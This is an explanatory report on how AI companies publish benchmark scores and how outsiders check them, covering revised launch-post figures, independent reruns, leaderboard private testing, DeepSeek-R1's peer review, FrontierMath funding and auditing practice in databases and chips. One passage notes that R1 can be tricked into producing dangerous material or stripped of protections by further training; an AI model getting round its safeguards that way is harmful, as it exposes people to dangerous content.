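OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra still lacked basic facts. Anka Reuel, who led the Evaluation Cards study, and Mike Hardy, another Stanford researcher, told *Fortune* magazine that the card gave barely any details of the company's internal test of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. It did not even give the number of questions. Some companies have probably improved their reporting of some tests, but someone would need to repeat the STREAM comparison on 2026 system cards to find out how far the improvement goes.

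### OpenAI's changes to the Astra launch post

OpenAI published its launch post for GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September 2026, then withdrew it and reposted it later that afternoon with different scores. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) reconstructed the changes for *Fortune* from copies saved by an internet archive. Astra's predecessor is GPT-5.6 Sol, and the latest model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic was Fable 5.1.

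| Score in the launch post | First version | About 5:20 p.m. | Following day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath, Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| FrontierMath, Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |

Astra's lead over Fable on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, therefore grew from 9.8 points to 19.6 and then shrank to 14.6. The FrontierMath scores in the table are all consistent with a test of 41 problems. If the test had 41 problems, Fable's drop of almost ten points means it solved four fewer problems.

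Not every change favoured Astra. Two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on a health benchmark. On a cybersecurity test, OpenAI raised the score of its own older model from 5.5% to 11.5%, which made Astra's improvement look smaller. OpenAI later considered going back to 5.5%, because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy.

OpenAI told *Fortune* that it had withdrawn the post for reasons unrelated to the scores. It said the changes were fixes meant to give its best estimate of how the available models perform, and that most scores vary by a few points depending on the exact model version, the scaffold and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was also not surprised by late changes, since test setups are often still changing in the last days before a launch.

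This is a reasonable explanation for small changes, such as the rise in Astra's coding score from 57.7% to 57.9%. It is less satisfying for a hallucination rate that halved and then returned to its original value by the next day. Variation between OpenAI's own runs also would not explain Fable's three different scores, because, according to Forlini, OpenAI usually takes rivals' scores from published leaderboards instead of running their models itself. The changes don't show that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone, but readers can't tell from its general explanation which figure was wrong or why.

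A journal that follows the usual norms would have published a dated notice listing each change and kept the earlier versions available. Readers of the launch post had to rely on a reporter and an archive. Chen wants companies to adopt a similar norm and state what changed in the assessment whenever they revise a score.

The web post's one advantage was speed. OpenAI restored the original hallucination rates within about a day, whereas the glyphosate retraction took years. Companies could make changes just as quickly without hiding them by listing each change and its date below the chart. Batzner and colleagues' repository already does something like this. Nobody can alter a record after the repository accepts it, and corrections and retractions appear explicitly.

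Peer review before publication would have done little here, because it would have covered only the first version of the post, and several scores in that version were gone three hours later.

### What a reviewer could find without the runs

A reviewer could notice many of these omissions by reading the report, but would often need more than the report to check the company's answers about them.

| What the report leaves out | Could a reviewer notice from the text? | What would settle it |
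|---|---|---|
| Temperature, answer length, tools | Yes | Logs of the run |
| Number of questions or margin of error | Yes | The benchmark's documentation and the number of runs |
| Where rivals' scores came from | Yes | The original source, or a new run |
| Human scores for comparison | Yes | Published results, if people took the same version |
| Why the results mean a model is safe | Yes | The company's reasoning, with thresholds set before the test |
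| Unfavourable benchmarks | Only if a well-known one is missing | A complete record of the company's tests |
| Discarded versions of the model | No | A complete record of the versions tested |
| Reasons for a later change in a score | No | Logs from before and after the change |

The studies in this section mostly counted omissions that a reader can notice, because outsiders can't count the others. These counts could fall to zero even if companies were still hiding their worst results.

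Reviewers would also have to ask for missing information, and in medicine, reminding them to use a checklist has barely helped. An editor could do more by refusing to send a report out for review until the company had supplied the missing evaluation settings, much as medical editors refuse unregistered trials. Checking for these settings wouldn't require much expertise, and it would leave reviewers more time for harder questions, such as whether the benchmark is a suitable test of the company's claim.

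Some faults can't be seen even in a complete report. Batzner and colleagues re-ran tests from HELM, a set of benchmarks from Stanford University, and compared the individual answers with HELM's official records. On one reasoning test, the official answers from the Pythia family of models were blank and had scored zero. When they ran the models themselves, they got real answers and scores that were low but above zero. A reviewer who saw only the official table would probably have concluded that the models were bad at reasoning. Batzner and colleagues could find the fault because HELM had published the answers as well as the scores.

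Companies sometimes have good reasons not to publish such records, especially for tests about weapons. The STREAM checklist therefore doesn't penalise a company for withholding sensitive details if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government institute, that publicly vouches for them. That body could confirm the temperature or the tools from the logs of a single run, but it would need the logs of every run to confirm that the company hadn't left out unfavourable results.

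## Whether company scores hold up when outsiders run the tests

Outsiders can check a company's score without seeing its logs by rerunning the test, if the benchmark is public and the model is on sale. On one widely used benchmark, companies' scores have held up well.

### Eight developers' scores on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions, with its own results. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers, and all eight models were released between 2023 and 2025.

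| Model | Published score | Independent score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of these gaps was statistically significant. For each model, Epoch AI divided the gap by the standard error of its own score, which was between 2.0 and 3.2 points. A result beyond 1.96 in either direction would have been significant, but none went beyond 1.0. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

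This is good evidence against gross exaggeration on GPQA Diamond, but the statistical test could easily miss a small exaggeration. A gap had to exceed about four points to be significant for the most precisely measured model, and about six for the least. If a company overstated its score by three points and the standard error was 2.7, the test would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting it. The test could also miss the gain of about five points that a company might get on a benchmark this short by publishing the best of ten equally good versions.

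Pooling the eight models makes the comparison more sensitive. On average, the developers' scores are 0.7 points higher, with a margin of error of about 1.9 points, so the data are consistent with either perfect accuracy or an average overstatement of two points. Mistral had not published a GPQA score for its model, so Epoch AI used another tester's figure that Mistral had endorsed. Without Mistral, the average gap is 1.1 points.

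Outsiders could compare scores more precisely if companies published their models' answers. Most of the standard error seems to come from the small number of questions, and the companies presumably used the same questions as Epoch AI. Comparing the answers question by question would remove the error that comes from which questions happen to be on the test.

Including only one model per developer also left out at least one case where an outside score fell well below the company's. Anthropic claimed a GPQA Diamond score of 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take three points. It believes different settings explain the gap but could not work out which ones, because testers often don't report their prompt and temperature.

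### Comparisons on more benchmarks

*Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety research programme SPAR, reports a larger gap. SPAR fellow Sam Donahue collected 194 pairs of scores across 15 benchmarks. In each pair, a developer and an independent tester had run the same model on the same benchmark. Developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.51 to 6.55).

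Donahue drew on Epoch AI, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, and LLM Stats, a site that collects developers' own scores. Language models matched the different names used for the same model or benchmark. SPAR's *How We Built This* describes further checks on whether the test setups matched, and an audit that found 27 problems with the method. One was a bias towards the reasoning versions of models. A model can score much higher with reasoning on than off, so a few mismatched pairs could produce a large gap between developers' and outside scores even if developers hadn't exaggerated.

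SPAR also contradicts itself about the size of the gap. Its example of a matched pair is MiMo-V2-Flash, for which the developer reported 83.7% on GPQA Diamond and Artificial Analysis reported 83.5%. SPAR calls this 0.2-point difference typical of the overall average, which can't be true if the average is 5.0 points. The 5.0-point figure could still be right, since many benchmarks are more sensitive to setup than GPQA Diamond, but it needs confirmation.

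*About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) found no significant difference between American and Chinese developers, with a p-value of 0.13. SPAR's summary of the results gives 0.29, but neither value is close to significance. If developers everywhere overstate their scores by similar amounts, rankings will be less distorted than the scores themselves.

A bigger comparison should be possible, because Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, found 824 cases in which Artificial Analysis had tested a model on a benchmark that its developer had also reported. They were studying how to combine scores into a single ranking, not whether developers exaggerate. Adding independent measurements to a ranking of 354 model configurations based on developers' scores moved the configurations by about four to six places on average, partly because the repeated benchmarks received extra weight.

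### How far the setup alone can move a score

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with 48,662 questions in total, by running ten models on them. They found 15 kinds of setup features that could change a score without any change in the model.

Some of these were bugs. The benchmark SecEval limits answers to five tokens (pieces of words), but the service that Berriche and colleagues used to run GPT-5.4 requires a limit of at least 16. Every request failed, and the model scored 0.3% only because the scoring code found a few correct letters in the error messages. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. Another benchmark stopped each answer at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break while it was still reasoning, so its answers were empty. Fixing this raised its score by 85.9 points.

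A bug can also inflate a model's score. On one task in CTI-Bench, the scoring code ignored any answer it could not read. It could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers, and both were correct, so the model scored 100%. Counting the unreadable answers as wrong would have given it 0.2%.

Other differences in scores came from reasonable choices about how to run a test. On RedSage-Bench, a tester can let the model write out its answer or measure which of the listed options it assigns the highest probability to. Gemma-4 scored 45.7% by the first method and 86.6% by the second, while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% and 59.2%. Each developer could choose the method that favored its model and truthfully report that it outscored the other.

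These are extreme cases. The choice between those two methods changed the median affected model's score by only 2.8 points. Different rules for extracting the answer from the text had a median effect of 1.3 points, although one model's score moved by 79.7 points. A few other faults typically had much larger effects.

Berriche and colleagues then ran all eight benchmarks under a more uniform setup. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. On a test of 100 computer security questions, the new ranking partly reversed the old one, with a correlation of −0.47 between them. All four models that specialise in cybersecurity fell three to seven places on that test. The correlation was between 0.42 and 0.73 on six of the other benchmarks and almost zero on SecEval.

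Berriche and colleagues acknowledge that their uniform setup is not the only defensible one, so the new rankings are not necessarily the true ones. But the audit shows that comparing scores from different sources is risky. More than half of the reports Türkoğlu examined made such comparisons for at least some rival models. The audit also shows how an outsider could wrongly accuse a company of exaggeration. Someone who trusted SecEval's own code might have published a score of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 and concluded that a claim of 81% was false.

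Following the documentation would not have prevented most of these problems. Berriche and colleagues recorded nine settings for each benchmark, or 72 in all, and could not reproduce 44 of them from the documentation alone. For CyberMetric, the paper and the released code specify different levels of randomness for the model's answers, and switching between them changed a model's score by 40 points.

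### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, runs its own test of companies' models. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into points so that a model leading by *d* points should win with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A model with a 17-point lead should win 52% of the time, and one with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time.

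In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that companies still had considerable influence over which scores the public saw. They analysed about two million votes on 243 models and monitored the site from January to March 2025. Shortly before releasing Llama 4, Meta had 27 unnamed versions on the main leaderboard and another 16 on a leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and academic labs had none. A company could see each version's score, release the version it preferred and leave the other scores unpublished.

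Singh and colleagues tested what such a company could gain. They submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B without telling the site's operators that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four models from other developers between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. Those scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

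The 17-point gap between the identical copies was luck, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. A company that published only the better score would benefit from that luck. With margins of error this wide, the best of 27 equally good versions would on average score more than 20 points too high. The study's own simulations are less helpful because the estimates drawn from them seem inconsistent. Singh and colleagues estimate in one passage that testing ten versions adds about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50.

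Private testing also gives companies data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data from Arena and OpenAI received 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. They also trained a model on different mixtures of examples. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for its performance on other tasks.

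Eight of the study's 13 authors worked at the AI company Cohere or its research lab, and Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of their models less often than its commercial rivals.

Meta entered a different version of Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard from the one it released for download. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the site's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the customized model's contests and added the downloadable version to the site.

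### The operators' reply and the new rules

Arena disputed much of the study. It said that its policy on private tests had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. It pointed out that the simulated gain of 100 points depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differed. It estimated that a company that tested 50 versions with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and that the gain would disappear as people cast new votes after the release.

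The operators were right that the two identical models' scores were statistically compatible. They also objected that ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts with a language model as judge, is not the same as their site. The two sides also disagreed about how much of the site's activity involves open models, but that dispute is mostly resolved. The operators put the share at 40.9% and accused the study of leaving out open-weight models. The study's figures for open-weight and fully open-source models now add up to 38.6%.

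New votes remove the luck from a published score, which is an advantage over a benchmark that a company runs once. But readers still can't tell from them how many versions the company tried, or how badly the others did. Willison was disappointed that the operators didn't address this, and argued that the arrangement encourages companies to game the system. The operators think it is good if private tests help companies find their best model. That is reasonable if visitors' votes reflect what users need, but less so if a version wins mainly by suiting voters' tastes.

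Arena's rules have since become stricter. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy dated 30 April 2026, the site marks the score of any model it tested anonymously before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. In its 2025 reply, Arena had planned to do this only for companies that tested more than ten versions at once. A company that offers a model on the site before its public release must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the released version, and the site removes it from the leaderboard if the two turn out to differ. The site also has a public list of retired models, which partly addresses Singh and colleagues' complaint that it had quietly stopped showing 205 models.

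Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, still lets companies test several versions of a model and keep the results private. Singh and colleagues had wanted the site to publish every result permanently and set a public limit on private tests, such as three versions at a time, but the policy does neither.

### A hospital's test of Epic's sepsis model

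Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from Epic, a company that sells electronic health records, to warn staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's records. It was much less accurate than Epic had stated and missed most of the patients who developed sepsis.

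Epic disputed the findings. It later revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Part of the gap may have come from the test setup, because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined the onset of sepsis differently. But that would not make Epic's figure more useful to a hospital that had relied on it. For example, if an accuracy score counts warnings about patients whom doctors are already treating, a hospital can learn little from it about whether the model could help.

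The outside test found the problem because the hospital had both the model and records of what happened to its patients. Peer reviewers who had only Epic's account of its results could not have found it. Letting an outsider repeat Epic's original test would not have been enough either, because the same patients and definition of sepsis would probably have produced a similar score.

### Telling the causes apart

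An outsider whose score differs from the company's first has to rule out chance, especially if the difference is small. Lin and Lin split saved answers to three mathematics competitions in half and picked pairs of leading models that differed by a single correct answer in the first half. In eight of 32 cases, the model that was behind in the first half was ahead in the second.

If chance can't explain the gap, there are four other common causes. Two of them usually don't produce a gap when an outsider repeats the test the company advertised.

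| Cause | Likely result of repeating the advertised test | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Different setup | The score changes | The gap closes when the outsider uses the company's setup |
| Different model version | The score changes, even with the company's setup | Records of the exact version, or answers from both versions |
| Training on the test | The score holds up | The model does worse on new questions of equal difficulty |
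| Selective reporting | The score mostly holds up | Results for the benchmarks or versions the company left out |

Different setups are the easiest cause of a score difference to confirm if the company has saved its model's answers. Berriche and colleagues often rescored the same answers under a different rule, so the model could not have caused the difference. If the company used a different prompt or limit on answer length, an outsider has to run the model again. In either case the outsider needs the original settings, which Reuel and colleagues found were almost never in developers' records.

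Version differences are harder to investigate because a company can change a model without changing its product name. Llama 4 Maverick was a simple case, since one version was on the leaderboard and anyone could download the other. A version difference also seems to partly explain why OpenAI's o3 did worse on FrontierMath in outside tests than OpenAI had advertised, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Written confirmation of the kind Arena now requires helps only if someone can check it. A company could publish a digital fingerprint of the model file it tested, but an outside auditor would still have to confirm that customers were getting that file.

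A model that saw the questions and answers during training will probably score as well for an outsider as it did for the company, so neither Epoch AI's GPQA comparison nor SPAR's paired scores can detect this problem. Testing models on new questions can reveal it. *Why the Leaderboard Lies* describes how researchers wrote GSM1k, a set of school mathematics problems meant to match an older one, and found that several families of models did noticeably worse on it. This result is convincing only if the new questions are no harder than the old ones. The researchers could check that by giving both sets to people, who are unlikely to have memorised either.

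Even then, a lower score on new questions doesn't prove that the company deliberately trained on the test. Benchmark questions circulate on the internet, and developers collect enormous amounts of text from it, so they may include the questions by accident.

An outsider would need to run more than one test to separate these causes. Suppose a company reports 80% and an outsider gets 74% with a standard setup. If the outsider gets 79% with the company's own setup, the setup explains five of the six points. If the model then scores only 70% on new, equally difficult questions with that setup, the nine-point drop suggests that the model had seen some of the old questions. Someone who ran only the standard test would have blamed the company for the six-point difference and missed the more serious problem.

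Selective reporting shows up only when someone runs tests the company didn't advertise. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, ran such tests on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race according to a US government benchmark* reports that CAISI found the model roughly as capable as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. The website Live in the Future notes that the model looked competitive on benchmarks from DeepSeek's own report but much weaker on CAISI's full set. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, it scored 46%, against 79% for the American model.

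But CAISI also chose its own benchmarks, and The Decoder suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI found that the gap between American and Chinese models was widening, while other independent measurements showed it staying about the same. An outsider's choice of tests can be as selective as a company's, so it would be better if someone without a stake in the result chose the tests before seeing any scores.

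### Whether the gaps favour the seller

The available comparisons suggest that companies' scores are somewhat higher on average than independent ones. Six of the eight gaps on GPQA Diamond favoured the developer, although that could easily happen by chance, and SPAR's average gap was five points in the developers' favour. Reuel and colleagues found that scores from different organisations often disagree, but their count of large gaps doesn't show whom the gaps favour.

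Some of the difference is probably the outsiders' fault. A developer knows how to get the best out of its own model, and most of outsiders' mistakes will lower its score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a test of several open models through different online services. Some services refused requests because of traffic limits, and some returned empty or unfinished answers. One never received the correct setting for how much reasoning to use, because it got lost between the intermediary OpenRouter and the service. Epoch AI deliberately counted errors as wrong answers here. It normally fixes them before publishing a score, but a less careful tester might not notice them.

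These problems are worst for new models, so the first independent scores after a launch may be the least reliable. Strict formatting rules can also lower a model's score. Epoch AI gives no credit on GPQA Diamond for an answer in the wrong format, and as a result a few older models scored about 15%, below the 25% or so expected from guessing among the four options.

Customers may run into some of the same problems as outside testers. If a model reaches its advertised score only through the developer's own interface, with a scaffold tuned to the model, the lower independent score could be a better guide for a business that plans to use the model another way. Whether the company exaggerated depends partly on whether it disclosed what the higher score required.

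The averages also leave out benchmarks for which the company published no score, so they can't show whether the company reported results only from tests on which its model did well.

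## Cases in which outsiders reviewed commercial benchmark results

Outsiders who rerun a company's test after launch can correct a score only after customers have seen it. Formal review of commercial results is rarer than these reruns. A journal reviewed one well-known AI model in 2025, and makers of databases and computer hardware have checked each other's benchmark results for decades.

### DeepSeek-R1 in *Nature*

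The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and described it in a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). On 17 September, *Nature* published a revised version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), along with the peer reviews. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

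*Nature*'s editors picked the referees, so DeepSeek had less control over who reviewed its work than a company that arranges its own review, as Anthropic does when METR reviews its risk reports. In response to the referees, DeepSeek added details about its training data and safety, and toned down language that made the model sound human. Some of that language remains in the published paper, which describes an "aha moment" during training, when an early version of the model began to write "wait" much more often.

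The most sensitive question was where R1's training data came from. In January 2025 the press reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. In the paper's supplement, DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1, contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly.

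DeepSeek released only samples of its data, so the referees could not confirm its denial. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, told the magazine that he couldn't be 100% sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method suggested it worked well enough without OpenAI's examples. That is better evidence than DeepSeek's word, although it shows only that DeepSeek didn't need the examples. Tunstall works for Hugging Face, and people had downloaded R1 from its website 10.9 million times. Such ties are hard to avoid when companies employ so many of the field's experts.

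### Contamination and safety

The Nature version also explains how DeepSeek tried to keep test questions out of the training data. The company deleted any text that shared a run of ten consecutive words or word pieces with a test question or its solution. This removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can't catch paraphrases, and that benchmarks from before 2024 may therefore be contaminated.

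Those benchmarks include GPQA Diamond, so the close match between DeepSeek's score and Epoch AI's doesn't rule out contamination.

R1's best-known mathematics result has a similar weakness. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, an American school contest held early that year, but the training data for the underlying model included material up to July. Solutions had been online for months, so readers have to trust that DeepSeek's filter removed them. The supplement also includes results from more recent contests, which are better evidence because DeepSeek is less likely to have collected their problems.

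Guo and colleagues concluded that R1's safety was "moderate" on its own, comparable to that of a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It did much better with DeepSeek's risk control system, in which a language model checks answers against a list of rules. But that system runs on DeepSeek's own service, so anyone who downloads R1 doesn't get it. Guo and colleagues also warn, as companies seldom do in launch posts, that people can trick R1 into producing dangerous material, such as plans for making explosives, or remove its protections by training it further.

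*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* introduces a commentary that faults DeepSeek's paper for disclosing too little about its training data, being hard to reproduce and including only limited safety tests. A stricter editor could have asked for more safety tests, but publishing all the training data would have been a much bigger demand, because it could expose DeepSeek to copyright claims and help its competitors.

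### What the reviewed paper reported

The Nature paper and its supplement describe the test setup far more fully than most developers' reports do. They give the temperature (0.6), the maximum length of an answer (32,768 tokens) and examples of the prompts. They also give the number of answers DeepSeek averaged for each question, such as 64 on AIME and GPQA Diamond, and 16 on Codeforces, a set of programming contests. The January preprint already contained some of these settings, so peer review can't account for all of this detail.

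DeepSeek also published unfavourable comparisons. The supplement compares R1 with its main rival, OpenAI's o1, on ten benchmarks, and each model led on five. DeepSeek copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, explaining that the model was difficult to access from mainland China. On AIME 2024, R1 led by 79.8% to 79.2%. The contest has 30 problems, so the lead is less than a fifth of a problem, and the supplement sensibly describes the two models as level in mathematics.

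The paper also gives scores for four earlier versions of R1. The first, R1-Zero, beat the final model on GPQA Diamond by 75.8% to 71.5% and on a Chinese mathematics contest by 88.1% to 78.8%. It was much worse at following instructions, so DeepSeek had a good reason not to sell it. The table shows that the final model didn't score highest on every test, but not how many other versions DeepSeek trained.

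Review had little effect on how people used the results. DeepSeek revealed in the supplement that training R1 had cost the equivalent of $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip. This figure excludes about $6 million for the underlying model and is less than 5% of the combined cost. Scientific American explained this in its article but wrote in the subheading that DeepSeek had made the model "for $300,000".

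### Eight months is a long time

DeepSeek's preprint appeared 34 weeks before the Nature paper. R1 had its greatest effect on the public in its first days, when it sent US stocks down sharply. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025 and moved its own service to a newer model in August. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the reviewed paper came out, but the paper still compared R1 with models from 2024. It also included a screenshot from 24 January showing R1 in joint first place on Chatbot Arena.

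The delay mattered less to researchers than to customers. A customer choosing between DeepSeek and OpenAI in February could have read only the preprint, but many researchers were still using or adapting R1 in September, and its training method had influenced much of the year's work.

Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* said that AI companies rarely submit their models for peer review, as DeepSeek did. Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, said that other firms should do the same. The leading American companies still announce their flagship models in launch posts and system cards. They have less reason to seek peer review than DeepSeek did, since they publish much less about how they train their models and may not want referees to ask about it.

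### OpenAI's money and FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, with problems it had commissioned from professional mathematicians. That December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved more than 25% of them, when no other model had solved as many as 2%.

OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), a critique of AI benchmarking, describes how the two organizations agreed to keep their partnership secret until o3 was announced. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train on them.

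Some of the mathematicians who had written problems learned of OpenAI's role only after the announcement. In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI acknowledged that the organization should have been more open with them and had been wrong to accept a contract that prevented this. He said Epoch AI had a held-out set of problems it could use to check OpenAI's results independently.

Branford and Kraft argue that the deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking. They don't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and they acknowledge that widespread deliberate misconduct is hard to prove. But a company can benefit from seeing a test without training on it, by using the problems to choose between versions of a model or to adjust the tools and prompts. OpenAI's rivals could not do the same, so comparing their scores with o3's would have been unfair even if OpenAI's score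 was honest.

The questions medical journals usually ask about a funder's role would probably have exposed the arrangement sooner, even if referees had found no fault in the mathematics.

### Why the released o3 scored lower

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI tested it and got a score of about 10%, far below the figure in the announcement.

Chance is a poor explanation for the gap of 15 percentage points. Epoch AI used 290 problems and thought that OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180. With sets of those sizes, the gap is about four times its standard error.

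The change in problems doesn't explain much of it either. A model that solved 25% of the earlier set would have solved 45 problems. If the later set included all 45, the model would score at least 15.5% on it.

The remaining possible explanations for the gap are the model and the test setup. OpenAI had said in December that it got its score by letting o3 use a great deal of computing power on each problem, and its chart also showed a lower score, close to Epoch AI's later result. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might also have used a more powerful scaffold. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said the released version was a different model, tuned for chat and product use. An OpenAI employee likewise said the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use.

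OpenAI's original score may therefore have been accurate for the system it tested. But customers couldn't buy that system, and most people remembered the 25%. A reviewer of the December announcement could have insisted on putting the lower score beside the higher one, but could not have known how OpenAI would change the model over the next four months.

### Corrections to the benchmark itself

In 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in FrontierMath. Mistakes in an answer key affect every model's score, and outsiders who rerun the test will get the same wrong scores as the company. Such mistakes can also help identify a contaminated model. If five of 100 official answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly should score 95%. If it scores 99%, its training data probably included the answer key.

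Keeping a benchmark's problems private makes contamination less likely, but it also means fewer people can check them for mistakes. Epoch AI's arrangement with OpenAI made this worse in one respect, because OpenAI had the best access to the problems and was also selling a model.

After the episode, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors at the start who was paying for a project and who would have access to their work. It also now describes OpenAI's access on the benchmark's website. These disclosures help readers decide how much to trust a score, but they don't give other companies the same access, and someone still has to test each model on problems its developer hasn't seen.

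### Certified auditors for databases

Database companies had similar arguments in the 1980s, when each published speed tests that suited its own products. In 1988 several of them founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), which sets standard tests of how quickly a system handles work such as bank transactions, and how much the system costs.

Before a company publishes a result on one of the main TPC benchmarks, an auditor certified by the TPC must approve it. The auditor checks the equipment, the prices and how the company ran the test. This includes checking that the database keeps its records intact after a failure, because a company could make it faster by leaving out the work that protects customers' data. The company must also publish a full report of the setup. Competitors then have 60 days to challenge the result.

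The company being tested chooses and pays its auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. But a TPC report also goes to competitors who know the technology and have an incentive to find mistakes, and the auditors depend on the TPC for their certificates. No one has run an experiment like the one in Gujarat to test how well this works.

Auditors can also approve a result that follows the rules but misleads customers. In 1993 a consulting firm accused Oracle of adding a feature to its database solely to raise its score on a TPC test. Oracle said the feature was legitimate. The TPC responded by banning features that were designed for the benchmark and had little use outside it.

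### SPEC and the Intel compiler

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) has competing makers of chips and servers among its members. Its benchmark SPEC CPU 2017 measures how fast a computer runs 43 test programs in four suites. A committee of members reviews the results that companies submit, usually over about two weeks, before SPEC publishes them.

SPEC's rules remove some of the choices that AI companies have. SPEC supplies the source code, which testers may modify only in very restricted circumstances. If testers run each program three times, SPEC's software uses the median time. Reporting the best of three runs would add 0.85 standard errors to a score on average, while the median adds nothing if the errors are symmetrical. The score for a suite also combines all its programs, so a company can't leave out the ones that run slowly on its machine. It can still withhold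 results for an entire suite, or for machines that did badly.

Testers also supply the compiler, the software that turns source code into instructions for a chip. In February 2024 SPEC added a note to more than 2,600 results it had already published, most of them for Intel's Sapphire Rapids chips. According to the note, quoted in Club386's *Intel is accused of cheating its CPU performance but not by AMD*, Intel's compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up one of the test programs. SPEC considered the method too narrow to help other software much.

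The suite's overall score is the geometric mean of a machine's scores on ten programs. A compiler trick that doubles the machine's speed on one program and leaves the other nine unchanged therefore raises the overall score by 7.2%. A customer whose own software doesn't resemble that program would get no benefit.

Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* described the compiler optimization as essentially cheating. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) said more mildly that SPEC had decided it was no longer acceptable. Compilers are supposed to make programs faster, so deciding when an optimization is too specific to a benchmark takes judgement. Many of the affected results came from server makers that had used Intel's compiler and may not have known about the optimization.

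The SPEC committee's first review had missed the problem in thousands of results. According to TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests*, an internal SPEC audit eventually led to the discovery. By then, Intel's Sapphire Rapids processors had been on sale for about a year. The correction was still useful because SPEC did not retire the benchmark until November 2026. SPEC left the old results online with a note attached, so customers could see which ones to ignore, and refused to publish further results from that version of the compiler.

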